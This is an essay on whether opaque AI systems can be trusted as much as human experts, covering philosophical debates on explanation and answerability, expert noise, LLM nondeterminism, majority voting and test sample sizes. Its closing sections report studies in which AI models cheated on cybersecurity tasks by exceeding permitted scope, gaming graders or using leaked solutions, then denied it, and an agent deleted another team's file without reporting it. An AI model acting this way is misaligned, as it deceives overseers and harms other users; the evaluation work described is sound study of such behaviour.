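Nobody can translate what an image-recognition network computes into a belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. Changing the second pixel to blue might make the network answer "dog" for one picture but make no difference for the next, so knowing the effect on one picture doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do with another. Engineers can build a second program to explain the network in simpler terms, but they can't confirm that the explanation matches how the network works. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper" black box and conclude that only an explanation of its design is adequate.

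But the design of a network like this doesn't explain much either. An engineer who knows how many layers it has and which pictures it learned from still can't say why it missed a particular poodle. Testers can change the picture and see what happens, as Felten suggested, but this finds errors without explaining them. Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, and users can often predict what they will do by treating them as if they had beliefs, but those reasons may not describe what produced the answer.

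### Reasons that people bind themselves to

Psychologists have good evidence that people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. In a "choice blindness" experiment that Peters describes, participants saw photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. By sleight of hand, the experimenter then gave them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Supporters of the double-standard argument cite results like this to show that people are as opaque as neural networks.

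Peters thinks they overlook how participants chose later. When researchers showed participants the same two faces again, those who had experienced the switch tended to pick the one they had given reasons for rather than the one they had originally preferred. Another team asked people to rate a political statement, then told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many accepted this and defended that view. A week later, their opinions still differed from their original ones, especially if they had given reasons. According to Peters, giving a reason is partly a commitment. The reason may misdescribe the past decision, but the person then tends to think and act in line with it.

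Other people help enforce the commitment. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will accuse her of being inconsistent, rather than calmly conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Knowing this gives her a reason to stick to what she said.

Peters contrasts this with a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, paired with a second program that explains the predictions. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the second program attributes a prediction to a prisoner's age when the first used ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the second program has no influence on the first. A parole officer who cited age as the reason would tend to give age more weight in later cases. People who are used to human explanations may therefore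 trust a program's explanations too much, by assuming that it too will act on the reasons it gives.

Peters thinks even an expert's hunches may have better origins than a program's. Medical students learn rules and the reasons for them, then practise until they can apply the rules without thinking. A senior doctor may be certain of a decision and unable to say why, but a teacher probably checked the reasoning at some point. Peters admits that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

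The weakness of this argument is that people can be consistently wrong. The recruiter's later consistency doesn't help the applicant she rejected for some other reason, and a doctor can follow a bad rule for thirty years. In the experiments, participants committed themselves to choices a researcher had invented for them. Peters also claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI systems, and knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

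Peters was writing about pairs of programs in which one decides and the other explains, whereas a chatbot does both. If it tells a patient that it suspects asthma because she wheezes at night, that sentence can affect what it says next, because it computes each reply from the conversation so far. A new conversation normally starts without that sentence. The doctor's commitment lasts longer because her colleagues and patients remember what she told them.

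### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI systems are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this settles whether they should be more transparent. The opacity of human thinking is stable, much the same from person to person, and fairly safe, whereas AI systems change fast and companies build them in different ways, from different data and for different purposes.

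Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who consider AI a threat to human survival. No human decision-maker, however opaque, would choose to turn the universe into paper clips, but these writers fear that an AI might, as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. Hill doesn't say they are right, but argues that nobody can reassure them by showing that AI systems explain themselves as well as people do, because a plausible explanation could hide the danger.

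Hill's other example is discrimination. Human racism is at least predictable, whereas an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The health-care program that ranked patients by predicted cost fits this quite well. A nurse choosing patients by hand might also have been biased, but probably not by estimating their future costs.

People are better at spotting errors they have seen before, but if human minds all go wrong in much the same way, a second opinion is worth less. Hill counts this uniformity in favour of human experts, while Longino's account suggests that it is partly a defect. The contrast in stability is also less clear than Hill makes it. AI systems differ a great deal from one version to the next, but a single version stays the same, so testers have time to learn its particular faults.

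### Who answers for an opaque program

Koskinen's objection concerns answerability, which means being open to questions and sanctions for one's claims. She distinguishes reliance from trust. A climber relies on a rope, but the rope doesn't betray her if it breaks, because only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can betray her. Scientists constantly use results that they lack the expertise to check, so they need trust in this stronger sense. They have to believe that their colleagues followed accepted procedures, reported what they found, and made acceptable choices, such as which risks of error to run. This trust has a rational basis because scientific communities train, review and police their members.

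Trust in instruments also depends on trust in people. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing how it works, provided that somebody trustworthy does know and takes responsibility for it.

Koskinen thinks that opaque AI systems break the chain. She borrows the idea of "essential" opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. A biologist could learn about microscopes, but no amount of study would let her or the developers follow all the computations in a large neural network. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how the network reaches its results, and the scientists who use it depend on it blindly.

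Koskinen illustrates what can go wrong with an experiment by Tom Brown and his colleagues, who designed a small, round, garishly coloured patch. When they put it in front of a camera, programs that identify objects in photographs labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Koskinen says the reason isn't entirely clear. A scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error.

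Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a program might count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. One reason to think so is that people rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works. In science, however, a researcher has to produce a justification that others can examine, whatever went on in her head. Historians, for example, don't accept a recollection as proof just because someone sincerely remembers it. Koskinen gives the same answer to the double-standard argument. A journal won't publish a finding because its author had a strong feeling, even though a court may rest a decision partly on a judge's impression of a witness. When an opaque program labels an image, it may provide no justification for others to examine, only the label.

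Koskinen does not object to scientists taking ideas from opaque programs if they justify those ideas separately. That exception covers much more now than when she wrote. Her examples were simulations and programs that classify images. A language model can produce an argument or a proof, which readers can examine regardless of how the model produced it. Her objection is strongest for verdicts given without reasons, such as a risk score or a label on a scan.

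### Reliability, and who established it

Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that scientists can use a program without trusting anyone to understand how it works, as long as it is reliable. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, which scientists use to predict the shapes of proteins even though its inner workings are opaque. Ortmann requires that experiments have convincingly shown the program to be reliable for the task at hand, and that the researchers who ran them be trustworthy.

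The second condition concedes a good deal to Koskinen, because somebody must still answer for the tests, even if nobody has to answer for what goes on inside the program. A score of 95% means little if the testers chose easy cases, left out the failures, or let the answers slip into the training data. Most readers can't tell whether they did, so they have to trust the testers to be honest and competent, and other specialists to expose bad work. The trust that Koskinen thought indispensable is therefore still needed, but in the people who tested the program rather than those who built it. Durán, who also argues that reliability can justify relying on an algorithm, counts the competence of experts and the culture of their research among the signs of reliability.

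If Ortmann is right about the second condition, a model's test results aren't a reason to do without expert communities, because the results get much of their authority from such a community. AI still has an advantage under this condition. Testers can score a program without understanding it, and one honest evaluation is evidence about every later answer of the same kind from that version, whereas a study of one doctor's diagnoses covers only that doctor.

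Some philosophers think that even established reliability isn't enough for knowledge. *The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who accepts a correct answer from a reliable but opaque system is merely lucky and doesn't have knowledge, because from the doctor's point of view the belief could easily have been false. But much the same seems true of a patient who accepts a correct diagnosis from a good doctor, and most people would say that she knows what is wrong with her. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists' grounds for relying on AI systems are new and differ from their grounds for relying on instruments or experts.

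### Whether following the norms is enough

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes a different part of Koskinen's argument. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything relevant about how it works, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and gives reliable results. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters thinks demands too much.

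Parents are responsible if their three-year-old son breaks a neighbour's window, even though they often can't tell why he does things and his brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, as Koskinen herself says. If responsibility required such understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions, which Peters finds absurd.

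According to Peters, scientists are trustworthy because they follow norms that their communities enforce. Developers can hold a model to norms too, by testing whether its results are reproducible and remain reliable under changed conditions, and independent auditors can check the developers' work. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would make it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. A company could say that nobody is fully responsible for its model because nobody understands it, even though the company chose how to build it.

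Peters's earlier paper says that people regulate themselves after giving reasons and AI systems don't, which might seem to conflict with the later paper. Peters acknowledges the difference but answers that developers can regulate the systems from outside. In a later reply, Koskinen denied that developers can be responsible, in the sense that matters for knowledge, for what goes on inside an opaque system. She also denied that programs built to explain such systems can supply the public reasons that science requires. Peters maintains in *Living with Uncertainty* that both are possible.

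The example of the child shows that someone can be liable for harm without understanding what caused it, but the parents' liability for a broken window gives no one a reason to believe what the child says. Holding someone answerable for a claim helps others check it when that person has to produce evidence and will suffer for getting it wrong. A company that sells a chatbot is in that position for its tests and its general claims about accuracy, but much less so for the chatbot's answer about one user's cough.

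Peters's view does have the merit of making much of the dispute something people can investigate, by comparing the norms AI developers follow, and how strictly anyone enforces them, with the norms of science. In 2024 Peters thought AI might well be behind science. Developers, companies and the scientists who use their systems had not yet agreed on rules for recording design choices, measuring performance and auditing models.

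### Depending on an answer that nobody understands

Hardwig argues that laypeople can rationally depend on doctors. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish this from depending on AI systems, because when a layperson depends on a doctor, somebody still understands the reasons. Other people can question that person, contest what they say and hold them to account. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, nobody can fill that role.

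Heidari and Mohseni make an assumption that favors AI: that it is more accurate and less biased than human researchers. Even so, they argue, its past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate in a new field or that it is pursuing human ends. Confirming these things requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the AI systems being checked. They conclude that such a check needs people who understand the subject, until there is one that works without them.

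Heidari and Mohseni argue that when researchers stopped understanding part of their work in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people. For example, few researchers could work out by hand what their statistical software does, but the specialists who write it understand it. Earlier tools also took over one step and left people to judge the result, whereas AI can take over all the steps, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes.

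The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to fill in any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that went through more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this counted as a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI system may produce a proof with no strategy that anyone understands.

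Heidari and Mohseni also reply directly to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science aims at understanding as well. That may be so, but whether an answer can be checked is a separate question. The patient wants to know whether she has asthma and how she would find out if the answer were wrong, and she can learn both without anyone understanding lungs better. Heidari and Mohseni themselves mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Trials and long experience can show that a treatment works even if its mechanism is unknown, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people use such a treatment as long as researchers label it as not yet understood.

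Much of what people ask chatbots is already well understood by somebody. For example, thousands of doctors can explain why a chatbot's claim that a cough at night suggests asthma might be right or wrong. The argument applies fully only to new results that nobody can yet explain.

Heidari and Mohseni also observe that current AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and that nobody can discipline them as a profession disciplines its members, although people can hold their developers to account. This applies to everyday answers too. A doctor who keeps misdiagnosing asthma may lose her licence. Nobody can threaten a model with that, but its developers can retrain or withdraw it, which is arguably a better remedy if the aim is to stop the error rather than punish anyone. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out that AI systems could one day be held accountable for their claims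 as scientists are, noting that communities decide who counts as a member and have changed their minds about this before.

### Signs that something is wrong

People who rely on an AI system also have to decide how much weight to give their own opinions. Some philosophers hold that when an authority is more reliable than you are, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict. For example, if a doctor is right 80% of the time and a program is right 90% of the time, a doctor who overrules the program whenever they disagree will still be right only 80% of the time.

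Lange thinks this goes too far. A program may have missed something the doctor knows, such as the patient's recent trip abroad, but its excellent record tempts her to assume that it has taken everything into account. If it gives no reasons and she has set aside her own, she is left with none. Lange thinks she should treat the program's output as strong evidence, add it to what she already knows, and normally defer to it unless one of the warning signs described earlier is present. Lange expected few current systems to warrant even this much deference, and thought narrow programs for reading medical images came closest.

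This only works if people can notice when a source is unreliable. Human experts show when they are going wrong by hesitating, contradicting themselves, reasoning badly or ignoring the accepted methods of their field. Lange thinks AI systems lack these signs, so someone who gets most of their information from AI may never find out that it is unreliable.

This was true of programs that return only a label or a score, but it is less true of current language models. Many of them write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and some, like AMIE, state how confident they are. A doctor who reads the trace may see that the model overlooked the patient's smoking or misremembered a dose. Anyone can also check for contradictions by asking the same question again. Human signs of doubt are not especially reliable either, since some experts are confident when they are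 wrong and others hesitate to be polite.

However, a reasoning trace is also text generated by the same model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. It is also most useful to people who know the subject. The patient could read every step about her cough and find nothing odd, even if a lung specialist would notice a problem in the second line.

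## Whether the same question gets the same answer

A doctor might read a patient's file and diagnose asthma, then read the same file months later, having forgotten it, and diagnose bronchitis. Psychologists call this kind of variation noise. It differs from systematic error, such as mistaking every case of a certain heart condition for asthma, which the doctor would repeat each time she saw the file. Researchers have often tested experts by giving them the same case again, and most chatbots don't reliably give the same answer twice. Both facts weaken one argument for AI, which is that anyone can rerun a program and get the same answer, while nobody can rerun an expert.

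### Experts who judged the same case twice

Companies sometimes discover by accident that their employees judge the same case differently. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial firm whose longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but quoted very different prices, and the customer went to a competitor.

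An insurance company tested how much its staff's judgments varied by having them assess identical cases separately. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between the prices that two underwriters set for the same policy was 55%, roughly the difference between $8,000 and $14,000. For claims adjusters deciding on payouts, it was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%. Their mistake is understandable, since a customer normally gets one quote and nobody sees what another underwriter would have charged.

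The audit compared different people, but *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of whether experts agree with themselves. 72 examiners each compared 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had already compared about seven months earlier, without being told they had seen them before. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners who had correctly declared a match did so again 89% of the time, and those who had correctly ruled one out did so again 91% of the time. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". When examiners had rated a comparison as difficult, they repeated only 69% of their matches.

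Examiners repeated their errors less often than their correct decisions. In the original test, they declared six false matches, and no two examiners made the same one. The researchers retested four of these errors and nobody repeated any, though that is a very small sample. Missed matches were much more common. The researchers retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a match, and the same examiner made the same mistake in 30% of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made it in 19%. So a second look by the same examiner would catch 70% of these errors, and a second examiner would catch 81%.

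These figures suggest that the examiners' errors were partly noise and partly systematic. The group wrongly ruled out about 9% of the true matches it compared. If every pair had been equally likely to fool every examiner, a second examiner would have repeated a colleague's miss about 9% of the time, not 19%. Some pairs must mislead examiners in general, and the higher figure for the same person suggests that some examiners also have individual habits that make them miss matches. Looking again did not make the examiners more accurate overall, because they also missed matches they had found the first time. A second look helps only if someone notices the disagreement and settles it.

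The biopsy result that would settle a disputed diagnosis also depends on a pathologist's judgement. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who reread breast biopsies six months after reporting on them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of DCIS (an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts) and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes an American study in which more than 100 pathologists read slides from 240 cases. Their overall agreement was 75%, and they classified 17% of the samples with abnormal but benign cells as DCIS.

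Experts do much better on a narrow question with a clear rule. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course for 751 pathologists on measuring a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Participants scored the same samples on two days. They gave the same answer on both days 96% of the time when judging whether a sample passed a 1% cutoff, and 91% of the time for a 50% cutoff.

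Peer review is noisy too. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They randomly chose 10% of the papers submitted in 2021 and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed about 23% of the 882 papers analyzed. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence ran the original version of the experiment on 170 papers in 2014 and got much the same result, which they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

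Much of this disagreement is about taste. NeurIPS can accept only a limited number of papers, and when the organisers asked committee members about the split decisions, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. But in some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the methods that the other had missed. A published paper may therefore contain an error that a different set of reviewers would have caught.

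Researchers can put the same question to experts again, but doing so takes time and extra work. The NeurIPS experiment added about 10% to the work of more than 9,000 unpaid volunteers, and the fingerprint researchers waited seven months so that the examiners would forget what they had decided. Asking an examiner about the same pair of prints a thousand times would not be useful, because the examiner would remember the earlier answers.

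### Why a model's answers vary

Developers can stop a chatbot from choosing words at random by setting its "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable word. The same question should then get the same answer every time.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether Qwen3, a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the same answer to the same question. The company gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

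The answers can differ because computers round most of the numbers in a language model to a few digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions.

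A model computes many long sums for every word. To save time, the server handles requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The chips split up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so they add the same numbers in a different order and the rounding comes out slightly differently. This rarely matters, because one word is usually much more likely than the others. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one ranks first. The model then computes every later word from a different text, so the two answers can drift further apart.

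An AI system can give different answers to the same question depending on what other requests its server is handling, which a user can't control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would give the same answers. Many engineers had blamed the variation on chips that do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the main reason by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times and getting exactly the same result each time.

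In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that one of the standard software libraries for Nvidia's chips could produce different answers even when the server handled a single request at a time, so batches are not the only cause. In one run, a word's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another word ahead. They also gave a model 188 tasks in which it had to issue a command to another program. Changing only the other requests in the batch changed the command in two tasks. That rate is low for someone asking a single question, but more of a concern for a company whose AI agents issue thousands of commands a day.

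Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new routines were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements.

Others have since made the remedy faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to a widely used program for running models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes similar routines with a negligible slowdown. Qi and colleagues ensure repeatability only for the requests that need it, and their method was more than twice as fast as the version built into another popular program. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism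 Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the idea to different types of chip by making the order of the additions depend only on the size of the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem".

Few users get repeatable answers so far. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling ten ordinary requests. Adding an eleventh that had to be repeatable slowed down all the others and cut the server's total output from 845 tokens a second to about 415, which may explain why engineers mostly use repeatable processing for debugging. Qi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that current systems for serving models still don't provide reproducible answers. A patient using a company's chatbot usually can't get exactly the same answer every time, though people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can if they set it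 up to do so.

Exact repeatability is most useful to someone running Felten's test of changing one detail of a case. Suppose a model recommends a benefit in 90% of runs on an application and refuses it in 10%. Two runs on the same application will disagree 18% of the time, so a tester who changes the applicant's race and sees the decision flip can't tell from one pair of runs whether race caused it. If the model is exactly repeatable, the change must have caused the flip. Otherwise, the tester has to run each version many times and compare the rates, which is still far easier than doing the same with an official.

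A perfectly repeatable chatbot could mislead a patient, though. If the model gives asthma a 51% chance and bronchitis 49%, a chatbot that always picks the likelier word will answer "asthma" every time. One that picks at random according to those probabilities will answer "bronchitis" about half the time, so a patient who asks several times will see that the model rates the two about equally likely.

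### Hard cases, new wordings and new versions

The differences between the Feynman answers were mostly harmless, since Queens is in New York City. On other questions, the conclusion itself changes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 two-to-one decisions by American appeals courts. They had a model summarise each case, with the names changed and the best arguments for both sides, and asked three leading models of the time which party should win. They asked each model each question 20 times at temperature zero. Across the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

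A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court. The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges in the original cases also disagreed. Still, a litigant who gets one well-argued answer can't tell that another run might have reached the opposite conclusion.

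Newer models seem more consistent, at least on other tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models stand by their own answers when asked to evaluate them, and repeated 200 of these tests five times. On average, a model gave its most common verdict on a test in between 83% (Mistral Large) and 96% (Claude Opus 4.5) of runs. The ranking means little because each model had only a couple of dozen repeated tests or fewer. Few of the tests can have been as finely balanced as a split appeal.

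People seldom repeat a question word for word, so it also matters whether a model still answers correctly when the question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants.

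Some of that drop comes simply from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will manage that only 89% of the time. But the stricter score is the one that matters to someone who wants to let a model work unsupervised. The weaker models' scores fell much further, in one case by 80 percentage points, though these models too could nearly always solve a problem at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests show how well a model can perform but not how badly it sometimes does.

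The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These results are probably less worrying for a patient who types out her symptoms than for one who uploads a photograph of a rash.

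A model can also change between one question and the next. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recorded the exact versions they used but warn that they can't guarantee others can reproduce their results, because the companies may change the models. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun it, even if the company keeps a copy. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can store the weights. Expert communities also lose members to retirement, but gradually rather than all at once.

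The same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (2025) explains that companies offering the same model may run it on different chips with different software, which can change the answers even when the weights are the same. Users therefore often can't detect an unannounced update by repeating an old question and looking for any difference. They have to compare how often each answer appears. If a chatbot suggested asthma in 90 of 100 conversations last month and in 60 of 100 this month, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have changed the weights or only the hidden instructions, and the user can't tell which.

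### What a majority of five runs can find

If answers vary at random, an obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the most common one. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991.

When a model's errors are random, taking the majority answer from five runs cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. Voting doesn't help if the model always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, because all five runs repeat each error and accuracy stays at 90%. In practice, a model will make both kinds of error. If it always fails on 5% of questions and its other errors are random, voting quickly brings its accuracy close to 95%, but further runs can't raise it above that.

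| Errors | One run | Majority of five | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 90% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Half random, half systematic | 90% | 94.9% | 95% |
| All systematic | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Taking a majority vote across runs can even reduce accuracy. If the model gets a question right in only 40% of runs, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), when a leading model got a question wrong on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, it typically chose the same wrong answer in all five runs. On one official test, GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right (97.4%) in a single run. If its errors had been independent between runs, taking the majority answer from five runs would almost certainly have got every question right, but the score stayed at 97.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score didn't change either, and Claude Opus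 4 gained two questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, repeated only 30% of their missed matches when they looked at the same prints again, though they changed more of the others to "inconclusive" than to a correct match. Their inconsistency made their errors easier to find. A model that gives more consistent answers is easier to experiment on, but asking it the same question again will expose fewer of its mistakes.

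Agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested AI agents on the same tasks repeatedly, for 8,000 runs in all, and counted how many different sequences of steps each agent took. Agents that took one or two sequences on a task were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% for those that took four or more. But the pattern reversed on hard tasks, where agents were wrong in 52 of the 61 cases in which they behaved consistently. Someone who takes consistency as a sign of accuracy will therefore be most misled on hard tasks, where they most need help.

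Average scores can mislead in the same way. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on practice questions for a qualification in managing software projects. A model's total score varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs. According to the study, this consistency should not be taken as correctness, since a model may misinterpret restrictive wording the same way every time.

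Repeating a question is therefore useful mainly when the answers disagree. If a chatbot tells a patient in one conversation that she may take two medicines together and in the next that she must not, she knows to ask a pharmacist. She still needs to ask if it tells her twenty times that she may, but the matching answers don't alert her to that.

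## What mass questioning, red-teaming and audits can find

To find an error that a chatbot makes every time, testers have to ask it many different questions and compare its replies with reference answers. They can also attack it, or search it for behaviour its makers never intended. Nobody tests doctors on anything like this scale, but the scale helps only if someone competent reads the answers and the model behaves the same way during the test as it does with patients.

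### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose a tester puts 300 different medical questions to a chatbot, and a doctor finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. The chatbot may still make mistakes that these questions happened to miss. If its true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 answers it is 1%, since a chatbot that got more than 1% of answers wrong would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 correct answers in a row.

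| Graded answers, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible | Grading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

A chatbot can answer 30,000 medical questions in an afternoon, but a doctor would need more than a year of full-time work to grade the answers. Even if the doctor found no errors, a service that used the chatbot to answer a million medical questions a day could still be giving 100 wrong answers daily.

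The same arithmetic applies to people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster in a particular operation. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon still can't rule out a risk of 3%. At 100 operations a year, reaching 300 would take three years, and reaching 30,000 would take 300 years. The chatbot therefore has an advantage, although grading limits how far testers can use that advantage.

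The formula can also overstate the risk. After 30 operations without a disaster, it allows a risk of up to 10%, which is far too high if similar surgeons have one disaster in a thousand operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining the clean record with what people already know. Patients know a lot about surgeons in general from many years of hospital records. A chatbot's previous version provides weaker evidence about the new one, which may behave differently.

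Finding no errors in 300 answers means much less if the questions are unrepresentative. Testers tend to write clear, complete questions, while a real patient may forget to mention the symptom that matters most. Repeating one question 300 times is also weaker evidence than asking 300 different ones. And if the doctor grading the answers notices only half of the chatbot's errors, 300 apparently correct answers rule out an error rate above 2%, not 1%.

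### Letting a program do the grading

Since experts' time is limited, many testers have an AI model read the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this when it measured how often AI models cheat on cybersecurity tasks by going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI checked its AI monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and improved it several times to reduce false alarms. It still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

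Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five of the leading models in that test cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking the models about their behavior was therefore a poor check, and the testers learned much more from the record of what the models had done.

How carefully someone reads that record may matter a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The researchers audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes came from cheating. Excluding those passes, the average score would have been 26.1%.

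Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found low rates of cheating. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found it in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The comparison is rough because these audits covered different models and counted cheating differently. CAISI built an AI tool to search its test logs and found models that had come across leaked solutions or had gamed the grader. The scores alone would have overstated what these models could do.

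Kouremetis also describes the effect of telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately. With the strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning than without one. Unlike people checking a profession, the researchers could give every model the same tasks, change only the instructions, and see which versions reduced cheating and which increased it.

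### A public record of cheating

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. In one test, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do ordinary jobs in which they could cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

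The test puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal lists:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
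| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
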